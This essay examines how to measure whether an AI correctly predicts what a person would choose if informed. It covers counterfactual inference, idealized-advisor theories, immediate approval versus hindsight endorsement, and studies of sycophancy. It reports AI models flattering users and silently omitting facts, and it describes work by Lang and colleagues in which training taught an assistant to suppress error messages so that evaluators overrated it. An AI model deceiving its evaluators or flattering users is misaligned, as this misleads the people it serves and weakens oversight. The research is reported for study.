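# Measuring whether a system correctly predicted what someone would want if informed

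## What is being predicted and why it cannot be observed

AI assistants book, buy and filter on people's behalf, often from a one-line instruction, and the person giving the instruction may lack facts that would change it. One proposal is that the system should follow the person's informed preference, meaning what they would choose if they had and understood a stated set of relevant facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses this as a partial solution to the problem of building AI around preferences that change. Each time such a system acts, it predicts what the person would choose if informed. This prediction is hard to check because the person usually never makes that informed choice.

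A traveller asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to a city she does not know. She is unaware that this flight lands 90 km from the city, after the last train has left. One system predicts that she would pay more for another flight if someone told her. A second system predicts that she would not, perhaps because she has little money and would be happy to sleep in the terminal until morning. The two systems book different flights, and if neither mentions the airport, she cannot tell that the assistant left anything out. Such silent omissions already happen. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models that save notes about their users, such as a wish for short answers, and apply them to later questions. Two of the five saved a planted line as the user's own preference in every episode and then dropped critical items from most later answers. Most omissions came with no signal to the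 user.

Five things are easy to confuse here. Her request is the sentence she typed. Her informed preference is the flight she would pick if she knew about the airport and the trains. The system's prediction is a guess at that pick. Her later endorsement is her opinion of the booking after she has arrived at midnight. The fifth is how well things go for her, which includes money, sleep, and whatever else makes her life better or worse.

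A request is weaker evidence of a preference than it looks. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects chose between lotteries and wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would later make similar choices for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through their choices than through the prompt, a quarter did better with the prompt, and for the rest it made no difference. An agent shown only two past choices matched its subject's choices as often as an agent given the prompt.

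Through luck, people can endorse a choice that went against their informed preference. Suppose the traveller, if informed, would have paid more for the nearer airport, but the system books the cheap flight and fog closes the nearer airport that night. She is delighted with the booking even though it was not what she would have chosen if informed. Some philosophers hold that satisfying an informed preference can also fail to make someone better off. She might choose the more expensive flight knowing all the facts and badly miss the money at the end of the month. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Critics such as Daniel Hausman reply that finding out what people would prefer if informed differs from finding out what is good for them. Researchers can measure a system's accuracy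 without settling that dispute, provided they do not treat high accuracy as proof that people are better off.

Let Y be the traveller's choice, equal to 1 if she takes the more expensive flight and 0 if she takes the cheaper one. Y(0) is her choice without the facts and Y(1) is her choice with them, so the facts change her choice exactly when Y(0) and Y(1) differ. Each system gives a probability p that Y(1) = 1. Suppose the first system gives p = 0.8 and the second gives p = 0.2. The first system's prediction was better if Y(1) = 1, and the second's was better if Y(1) = 0.

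### The missing counterfactual

The notation comes from the statistics of cause and effect. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) gave the name "fundamental problem of causal inference" to the fact that nobody can observe the same unit's response both with and without a treatment. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The test at the end gives the child's score under that programme, but there is no score under the other. For the traveller, the treatment is information. If she books without it, the booking shows Y(0), but there is nothing to score p against.

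Asking the traveller to choose both before and after telling her the facts relies on two assumptions. Her uninformed choice must not depend on when she makes it, and making it must not affect her later informed choice. The first may fail because fares change between the two questions, and the second because people like to stand by what they have just said. Holland illustrates similar assumptions with a light switch. Someone who flicks it feels sure of knowing the room both lit and unlit, but would be less sure if the light had been flickering on its own beforehand. Holland's statistical solution compares averages across people instead of finding both choices for one person, and it works well when the people who receive the facts are chosen at random.

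The problem is mild when someone can tell her the facts. If the assistant writes that the cheap flight lands 90 km out, after the last train, and that another costs €50 more, she picks one and Y(1) is observed. Y(0) may no longer be observable, but scoring p does not require it. For a single flight, a sensible assistant would therefore mostly tell her rather than guess. The problem becomes serious when an agent makes hundreds of small decisions a day for her, when understanding the facts takes training, when nobody can reach her in time, or when the system has already acted without telling her. Accuracy in the easy cases does not guarantee accuracy in these.

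A longer record of her past behaviour does not necessarily help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this using two possible worlds that produce the same distribution of records about a person, however long the records are, although she prefers action a₀ in one world and a₁ in the other. A procedure that uses only the records must behave identically in both. If it picks a₀ with probability q, it picks a₁ with probability at most 1 − q, so in at least one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time. For example, a hundred past bookings in which the traveller never thought about where the airport was do not show whether she would pay to avoid a night in the terminal. The proof applies only when the records from the two worlds are indistinguishable, and a single booking in which she knew about a remote airport and paid to avoid it would begin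 to distinguish them.

### How informed is "informed"?

Y(1), what the person would want if informed, depends on which facts she is given. If the traveller learns about the distance and the last train, she may switch to the more expensive flight. If she also learns that a night bus meets the plane, she may switch back. If she then learns that the bus stops at a depot on the edge of the city, she may change her mind again. Since Henry Sidgwick in 1874, philosophers have tried including every fact, as a theory of what is good for a person, but the attempt has run into trouble.

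The best-known version comes from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines a person, A, who is given complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. He calls this improved person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. He does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because A+ has different needs. Muehlhauser and crazy88 illustrate the difference in an essay on the forum LessWrong, where a woman who wants to see a film has reason to look up the showtimes but her fully informed counterpart does not. In Railton's own example, a traveller abroad named Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want him to want clear fluids.

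Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. He argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave them unable to judge another fairly. The most plausible fully informed adviser would therefore live every life in turn, lose his memory after each, and recover all the memories at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize Sobel's objections. Suddenly remembering a life may be so unlike living it that the adviser is no longer a fit judge, and the procedure might drive him insane. Advisers built from the same person at different ages may disagree, with no obvious way to settle the disagreement. Having known such perfection, an adviser may even decide that the original person, who is limited by comparison, would be better off dead.

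Connie Rosati added two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' failings may lack empathy, while her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, so she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to have, and anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have no character of her own left on which to base a preference. Norlin finds this objection vexing but does not consider it a proof. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, raises a more mundane difficulty. The adviser, A+, has to adjust his own wants to fit the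 situation of A, the person he advises, and the theory gives him no standard for doing so. If the standard is benevolence towards A, the theory defines A's good in terms of itself. Zhuang (2025) also suspects circularity, at least if the account is to have any normative force for the person concerned.

These objections apply much less to a prediction about a flight. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require full information. Muehlhauser and crazy88 make a similar point about AI: a method for finding out what someone values can be useful even if it is only roughly right, whereas a definition of the good must give a plausible answer in every case. Railton himself thought that questions about how desires would change under limited changes of belief have rather definite answers. He was more guarded about extrapolating from there to A+, which he made conditional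 on the order of learning not mattering in the end. Fumagalli also defends preferences formed on accurate information and considered judgement, rather than the ideal preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Evaluators should therefore write down the list of facts before they score anything, so that a question such as which flight someone would want, given the distance and the last train, has an answer or close to one.

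Someone still has to choose which facts go on the list. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers a usable criterion, which is to include information that gives the person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. The person does not need every detail. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, counts a preference as informed when it rests on information about the outcomes, and points out that people can prefer not to be mauled by a shark without having experienced it, even if some experiences teach things that nothing else can. Choosing the list also gives someone power. An airline's assistant, for example, could mention the night bus and leave out the depot. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises the questions of whether the "true" values behind people's corrected answers correspond to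 anything real, and whether someone could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A short, public list drawn up in advance addresses part of that worry.

### Telling and asking change the person

Even when the list of facts is fixed, telling the traveller those facts can affect her choice in ways beyond informing her. Y(1) is meant to be her choice given the distance and the last train. We can only observe the choice she makes after an assistant has brought these up, in a particular wording, while she was thinking about price. "No trains after you land" and "an hour by taxi" may both be true but lead her to different choices. Railton noted in a footnote that giving people the information may alter what one hopes to observe, and that merely asking about preferences, or reflecting on them, tends to affect them too. He took this as a reason for caution and for developing a theory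 of the disturbance, not for scepticism.

Y(1) should capture changes in preference that come from correcting false beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work by its own authors in which inaccurate folk theories shaped students' educational preferences, and correcting those beliefs changed the preferences. Other changes have little to do with facts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences may implicitly reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each either errs towards undesirable influence or is overly cautious. Influence is also a danger in measurement, because a system that both predicts Y(1) and words the disclosure can make its own prediction come true. It is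 therefore safer to have someone else inform the person.

### Ground truth, proxies, bias and noise

The ground truth is the correct answer against which an evaluator scores a prediction; here it is Y(1) for the stated facts. When evaluators cannot observe Y(1), they use a proxy, something observable that stands in for it, such as a thumbs-up after the booking, a complaint after the landing, or the choice of a similar traveller who knew about the airport. A proxy can be biased or noisy. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so collecting more answers does not remove it. A thumbs-up before the trip favours the second system, because the traveller has seen the low fare but does not yet know about the missing train. Noise is random variation, which tends to cancel over many answers. For example, the same woman with the same facts might answer differently on Tuesday and on Thursday. Noise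 is sometimes hard to distinguish from real change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines unstable answers to repeated dilemmas about who should receive a kidney, and suggests that where people were learning their own preferences as they went, their later answers deserve more weight than a simple average would give them.

Much of the training of today's assistants relies on a proxy of this kind, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to score each response, and adjust the assistant so that its responses score highly. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). Here r is the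 reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any difference into a probability, so equal rewards give 50% and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers choose r to make the preferences people expressed as likely as possible. Holland's problem applies here too, since each label records one person's reaction to one pair of responses and nobody sees how she would have reacted to the others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that averages over many raters can mislead when the raters also write the prompts. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions and also like more technical answers. Labels may also fail to reflect informed preferences. A rater who does not know where the plane lands can give only a Y(0) answer, which trains the reward model to score the cheap flight highly.

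## Approval given right after the answer

Most of the feedback developers collect arrives within seconds. A user reads an answer or sees that a booking has gone through, then presses thumbs-up, picks one of two responses, or carries on. Immediate approval is any rating or acceptance given before anyone knows the consequences. It costs almost nothing to collect, and companies have millions of examples.

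### How an omission raises the rating

The traveller's assistant reports that it has booked the cheapest flight. She imagines the trip, partly from that message and partly from what she already assumed about airports, and rates how good it seems. The facts about the flight affect her rating only through her beliefs, which the assistant has just helped to shape.

Some invented numbers show how much an omission can matter. Suppose the cheap flight saves her €50, and a night in the terminal is as bad for her as losing €80. If she knows about the airport and the trains, the cheap flight is €30 worse than the nearer one. If the assistant leaves them out, she may still assume a 10% chance of such a problem, and the cheap flight then looks €42 better (50 − 0.1 × 80). With €20 counting as one unit of reward, the σ formula that reward models use puts the chance that she prefers the cheap booking at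 σ(−1.5), or about 18%, if she knows, and σ(2.1), or about 89%, if she does not. The cheap flight looks better to her unless she puts the chance of a night in the terminal above 62.5%.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case, when theories of learning from human feedback still assumed that evaluators saw everything. In their model, the evaluator sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the course of events with the higher expected value under that belief. Training on such comparisons favours the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) that looks best to the evaluator. Suppose that this policy is not truly best, that the truly best policy does not look best, and that events fully determine what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues proved that the best-looking policy must then have at least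 one of two faults relative to the truly best one. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates the policy by more on average, so it looks better. In "overjustification", the evaluator underestimates the policy by less on average, but its true value is lower. They compare the second fault to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

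In one of their examples, an assistant installs two software packages while the evaluator reads a log, and it can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In simulations, the assistant switched to hiding errors at exactly the threshold the theory predicted.

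Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the evaluator could see. In four test settings where ordinary training never found the best policy, the corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck according to the paper. The correction cannot always work, because two different sets of values can produce identical feedback even with unlimited data. The theory also leaves out assistants that describe their own results to the evaluator. A booking assistant does this, so it can mislead in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

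### When the system departs from the request

Approval can mislead even when the assistant hides nothing. Suppose the traveller asks for the cheapest flight, but the assistant books one using the nearer airport and explains why. She now has the facts, so her reaction should be close to Y(1), her informed choice. But the flight is already booked, so she may approve it just to avoid the work of refusing it.

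Let v be the most she would pay to land at the nearer airport, and let c be the cost to her, in euros, of cancelling and rebooking, including fees, time and annoyance. If the assistant had asked first, she would have taken the nearer flight only if v was above €50. Once the assistant has booked that flight, she keeps it whenever v is above €50 − c. If c is €30, travellers whose v is between €20 and €50 keep a flight they would have turned down if asked first. An evaluator who counts acceptances as correct predictions would score all of these wrong guesses as successes.

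Defaults and politeness can also push people toward approval. A traveller with no strong view may take the existing booking as a recommendation and let it stand. She may also feel rude giving a thumbs-down after the assistant has done work for her and explained it nicely. However, some people dislike being overruled and will mark down a departure from their request even when it gave them what they would have chosen if informed.

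An evaluator can estimate the size of the default effect by varying which flight the assistant reserves. Suppose that, among travellers who all know the same facts, 85% end up on the nearer flight when the assistant has reserved it, but only 55% do when it has reserved the cheap one. If the evaluator assigned the reservations at random, the 30-point difference comes from the reservation, not from travellers' views of the airports. Asking before booking, with both flights shown side by side, avoids most of the problem but loses the convenience of an agent that acts alone.

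### Experiments with flattering advice

An assistant can also raise its ratings by agreeing with people. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy, and several recent experiments have measured how users rate it.

The best-known study is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared eleven AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute that an online forum had already judged, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed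 to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They did not seem to notice the flattery, and called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as others said this of the critical one. Stanford University's summary of the research (2026) suggests that the models' neutral, academic tone may be the reason. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model told him that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from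 a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a neutral chatbot weakens the comparison. They left one out because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. Without it, part of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of being told off.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored clearly higher for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but the two did not differ significantly in the practical advice and new perspectives they offered. In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the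 third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

So people still prefer flattery in a fairer comparison, although some of its harms may not appear there. In another study, of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other party more than a conversation with the neutral one did. The effects on judgement that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the critical chatbot, which could have made people more contrite.

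*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: an unmodified baseline, an "objective" version told to put accuracy first, and two versions with different degrees of sycophancy. On a test of truthfulness in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version scored 81.9%, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the objective version as significantly less satisfying than the other three and less trustworthy than the baseline. Ratings of the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline's, even though the most sycophantic version was far less accurate on the truthfulness test.

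That failure is less surprising than it sounds, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions, whereas the participants were discussing matters such as the four-day week, where they had little chance to notice the model's errors. The final emails were about equally good across the four versions, so participants who preferred a gentler assistant were not obviously worse off.

### Ratings in ordinary use

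People in experiments rate an assistant because someone pays them to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied people who used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for their own purposes. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the model confirms that the user's colleagues are spying on them.
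- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the model, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that the model wrote.

The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model graded the rest from none to severe. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the grades were within one level of the human's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "mild". Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any of the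 three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, but they also looked for signs that it had happened. In 0.048% of the December conversations, users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the model's advice and then disowned what they did, saying things like "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so.

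The ratings come from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions between October 2024 and November 2025 in which users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and this held across subject areas. It was also above 79.8% where users had already adopted false beliefs, but substantially below it where they had come to disown an action or a value judgement.

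The result for false beliefs is what we would expect from the flight example, because someone convinced that the model has uncovered a plot has no reason to give it a low rating. The low ratings for disowned actions follow partly from the definition, since a conversation counted as one only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the AI. These users had also seen how their message was received before they rated the conversation, so their thumbs-down did not measure immediate approval.

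Sharma and colleagues are careful about what the ratings can support. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and people who rate may differ from those who do not. Most importantly, nobody rated an alternative answer, so the data cannot rule out that a user who enjoys talking about a spiritual calling would also have given a thumbs-up to a more sceptical reply.

Users may also want to hand over some decisions. In one of the paper's test prompts, a user who has a report due at five and has not eaten by one in the afternoon asks the model to "just decide for me". The paper's grader counts a reply that does so as supporting disempowerment, but the user might well want that reply even if they knew all the facts. The ratings of reality distortion are therefore the most useful of the three for judging informed preference, because in those cases the user approves while lacking a fact.

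Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would pass the bias on. They used a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. A Claude model wrote 3,600 conversations meant to elicit a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 responses to each. The preference model then selected the response it scored highest from sets of up to 32, with larger sets giving its scores more influence over the result. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering replies among the selected responses should have risen if the model rewarded them and fallen if it penalised them, but it changed little.

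This preference model was therefore less skewed than the raw thumbs ratings, but training a system against it would not reliably remove the problem, because it sometimes chose a disempowering reply over a better one. However, the prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy. The grader sometimes labeled identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

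### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make it sycophantic, as OpenAI had already found. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

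The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed to the episode, but OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

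Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the users had responded well. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people approve of immediately, and the trial measured that same immediate approval, so it could not reveal the bias. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the user trials look good.

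### What immediate approval measures well

Immediate approval is a good measure of whatever the user can see for herself. The traveller can check the date, the destination, the price and the spelling of her name as soon as the confirmation arrives. A programmer can often run the code and see whether it works. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof for the ideal case, in which evaluators see everything that happened and choose according to the σ rule. Enough comparisons then reveal the value they place on every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

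Approval is also good evidence of how someone experienced the conversation. When participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study said they felt understood, they were the best authority on whether they did. For someone who wants ten minutes of company, that experience may be most of what matters.

A thumbs-down is often more informative than a thumbs-up. When OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with its thumbs data, it still noted that a thumbs-down usually means there was a real problem. A traveller who gives a thumbs-down because the flight leaves on the wrong day has found a definite error, while a thumbs-up would show only that she hadn't noticed one.

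## Endorsement after the facts or the outcome are revealed

Hindsight endorsement is a person's judgement that an answer or action was right, made after facts or outcomes have been revealed. For example, a traveller who has seen only the fare cannot judge the airport, so she can be asked again later, when she knows more. By then, however, good or bad luck may have affected the outcome, and she may have forgotten what she originally wanted.

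### Facts, outcomes and experience

Suppose the assistant books the cheap flight, and someone later asks the traveller whether that was right. The meaning of her answer depends on what she has learned since.

An assistant might book a cheap flight for a user who learns only the next day where the plane lands and when the last train leaves, facts the assistant could have told her before booking. If she still approves, her approval is good evidence that she would have chosen the flight if informed, although the existing booking may sway her a little.

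She may also have learned how things turned out. If she approves only because fog closed the nearer airport, her approval is weak evidence of what she would have chosen, since nobody could have told her about the fog when she booked.

Finally, she may have learned what a night on a bench in the terminal is like. She could have known every fact on the list and still misjudged how long and cold the night would feel. Her verdict may now be a better guide to her next trip than her informed preference was, but she now knows more than the stated facts.

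A traveller who lands at midnight learns both the facts and the outcome within a few hours, so a single question afterwards can't separate her reactions to them. To measure only her reaction to the facts, an evaluator should reveal them after she books and before she flies.

### Second ratings in everyday use

Few researchers have followed people after an AI's answer to see what came of it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, did this with a browser extension called BITE. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for one of nine kinds of task, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE prompts them to rate the answer. It then monitors their Gmail for emails on the same topic. If one shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the original question and answer again and prompts the person for new ratings. For example, a hotel confirmation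 could trigger new ratings for an earlier conversation about where to stay.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Most of the changes were for the worse:

| Rating | Fell | Rose | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 32 | 8 | .045 |
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | above .1 |
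| Clarity | 29 | 0 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | .083 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and the evidence for it is weak. With five independent measures, at least one would have a p-value below .05 by chance alone more than a fifth of the time. The p-values also seem too high given the counts, since 29 independent changes would almost never all go in the same direction by chance. The test probably compared averages for each participant, which is sensible when one person supplies many ratings but leaves at most eight data points.

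Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations and travel under 6%. Students usually want a correct answer, so when a student's rating falls, it is most likely because the answer had an error, and rarely because the model misjudged what she wanted.

The participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. One woman relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues, until one told her the policy no longer applied. Someone could have told her this at the start, so her lower opinion of the answer is close to the one she would have had if informed. Another participant followed a recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and found the meal disappointing, but she had not rated that conversation in BITE. A third read several papers after discussing a school project and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

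The woman who tried the recipe said that the repeated surveys had also made her more aware of how readily the model agreed with her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias. An email match also does not confirm that anyone acted on the answer.

People's opinions of an AI can change simply because they keep using it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship topics with an AI on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did. A larger version of the BITE study would therefore need a comparison group that gives second ratings without having learned anything new.

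### Following advice, approving of it and being better off

The UK government's AI Security Institute led a much larger trial with a longer wait before follow-up. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, which had also received suggestions from the chatbot.

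People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Even when an automated grader rated the stakes "high" or "very high", more than 60% said they had acted on the advice. Only people who act on advice see its results, so hindsight endorsement ratings leave out everyone who sensed that the advice was wrong and ignored it.

At the follow-up, participants also answered "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The two groups' answers did not differ detectably. People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and this gap was the same whether the advice was about a serious problem or a hobby.

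Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and similar matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. The difference had gone by the follow-up, so discussing a problem with GPT-4o brought no lasting gain over casual conversation with it. Every group had a conversation, so the trial cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

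Within both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who did not. The researchers assigned the conversations at random, but participants chose whether to follow the advice. Those who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better. Some may also have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers hoped for that.

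The well-being result does not show that GPT-4o misjudged what people wanted. Someone who takes advice to leave a job she hates may be anxious about money three weeks later, score badly on every questionnaire, and still say that leaving was right. When she endorses leaving, she is comparing it with what she thinks staying would have been like, while her score reflects how she feels now, whatever the reason. People also want things other than feeling good. A man may choose to nurse his father, knowing that it will exhaust him, and never regret it.

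Conversely, someone may feel good for two weeks after taking advice he would have rejected if he had known one more fact, especially if he still does not know it. To measure endorsement in a trial like this one, researchers would have to tell participants the relevant facts and ask whether the advice was right, as well as how they feel.

### Judging a gamble by its result

Suppose the traveller's cheap flight now lands shortly before the last train, and she has an 80% chance of catching it. If she misses the train, she needs a €180 taxi. The flight to the nearer airport costs €50 more. A 20% chance of paying €180 costs her €36 on average, so assume she would take the cheap flight if she knew all this. A system that books it for 1,000 travellers like her is right every time. But if they judge the booking only by whether they caught the train, about 200 of them will mark it wrong.

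A second system books the nearer airport for 1,000 similar travellers. It is wrong every time, but every traveller arrives without trouble, so its score could be close to 100%. Judging by results is biased towards the cautious choice. If the evaluator also tells these travellers whether they would have caught the train from the other airport, about 800 learn that they paid €50 unnecessarily. The second system's score then drops to about 20%, which reverses the ranking.

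Experiments show that people tend to judge by results, though not purely. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of obscure events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence that presented one of the four as the true outcome, though for most of these students the sentence was false.

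In one group, students who weren't told an outcome estimated the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won estimated it at 57.2%. Over 24 such comparisons, being told the supposed outcome always made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which details seemed important. For example, students who believed that the British had won thought it mattered more that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

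Asking people to set the outcome aside barely helped. The average gap was 9.2 points when Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and 8.7 when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know. Neither was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. A related study found a similar bias in people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

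A shift of this size could reverse the traveller's judgement. If missing the train raises her estimate of the original risk from 20% to about 31%, the average taxi cost rises from €36 to about €55. She will then sincerely say that she would have paid €50 for the nearer airport. An evaluator who wants to know what risk she would have accepted needs an answer she gave before the trip.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these findings, from 2021, and two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025. The successful one used 890 people and repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. It found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. The bias probably exists, but its size in a new setting, such as bookings made by an assistant, is unknown.

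Some of what looks like bias may also be a side effect of learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues had people estimate quantities and then showed them some of the true values. People later remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, and their estimates for new items improved. A traveller who misses the train may likewise judge tight connections better afterwards but misremember what she used to think of them.

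Outcome bias is a separate problem. Someone who knows the odds may still call a decision worse because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by stating the odds in each case. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with 0 meaning that operating and not operating were equally good.

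The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Students preferred the successful version in 44% of pairs and the failed one in 9%, and rated the two equally in the rest. Each student judged both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, none of whom judged both versions, and found the bias again.

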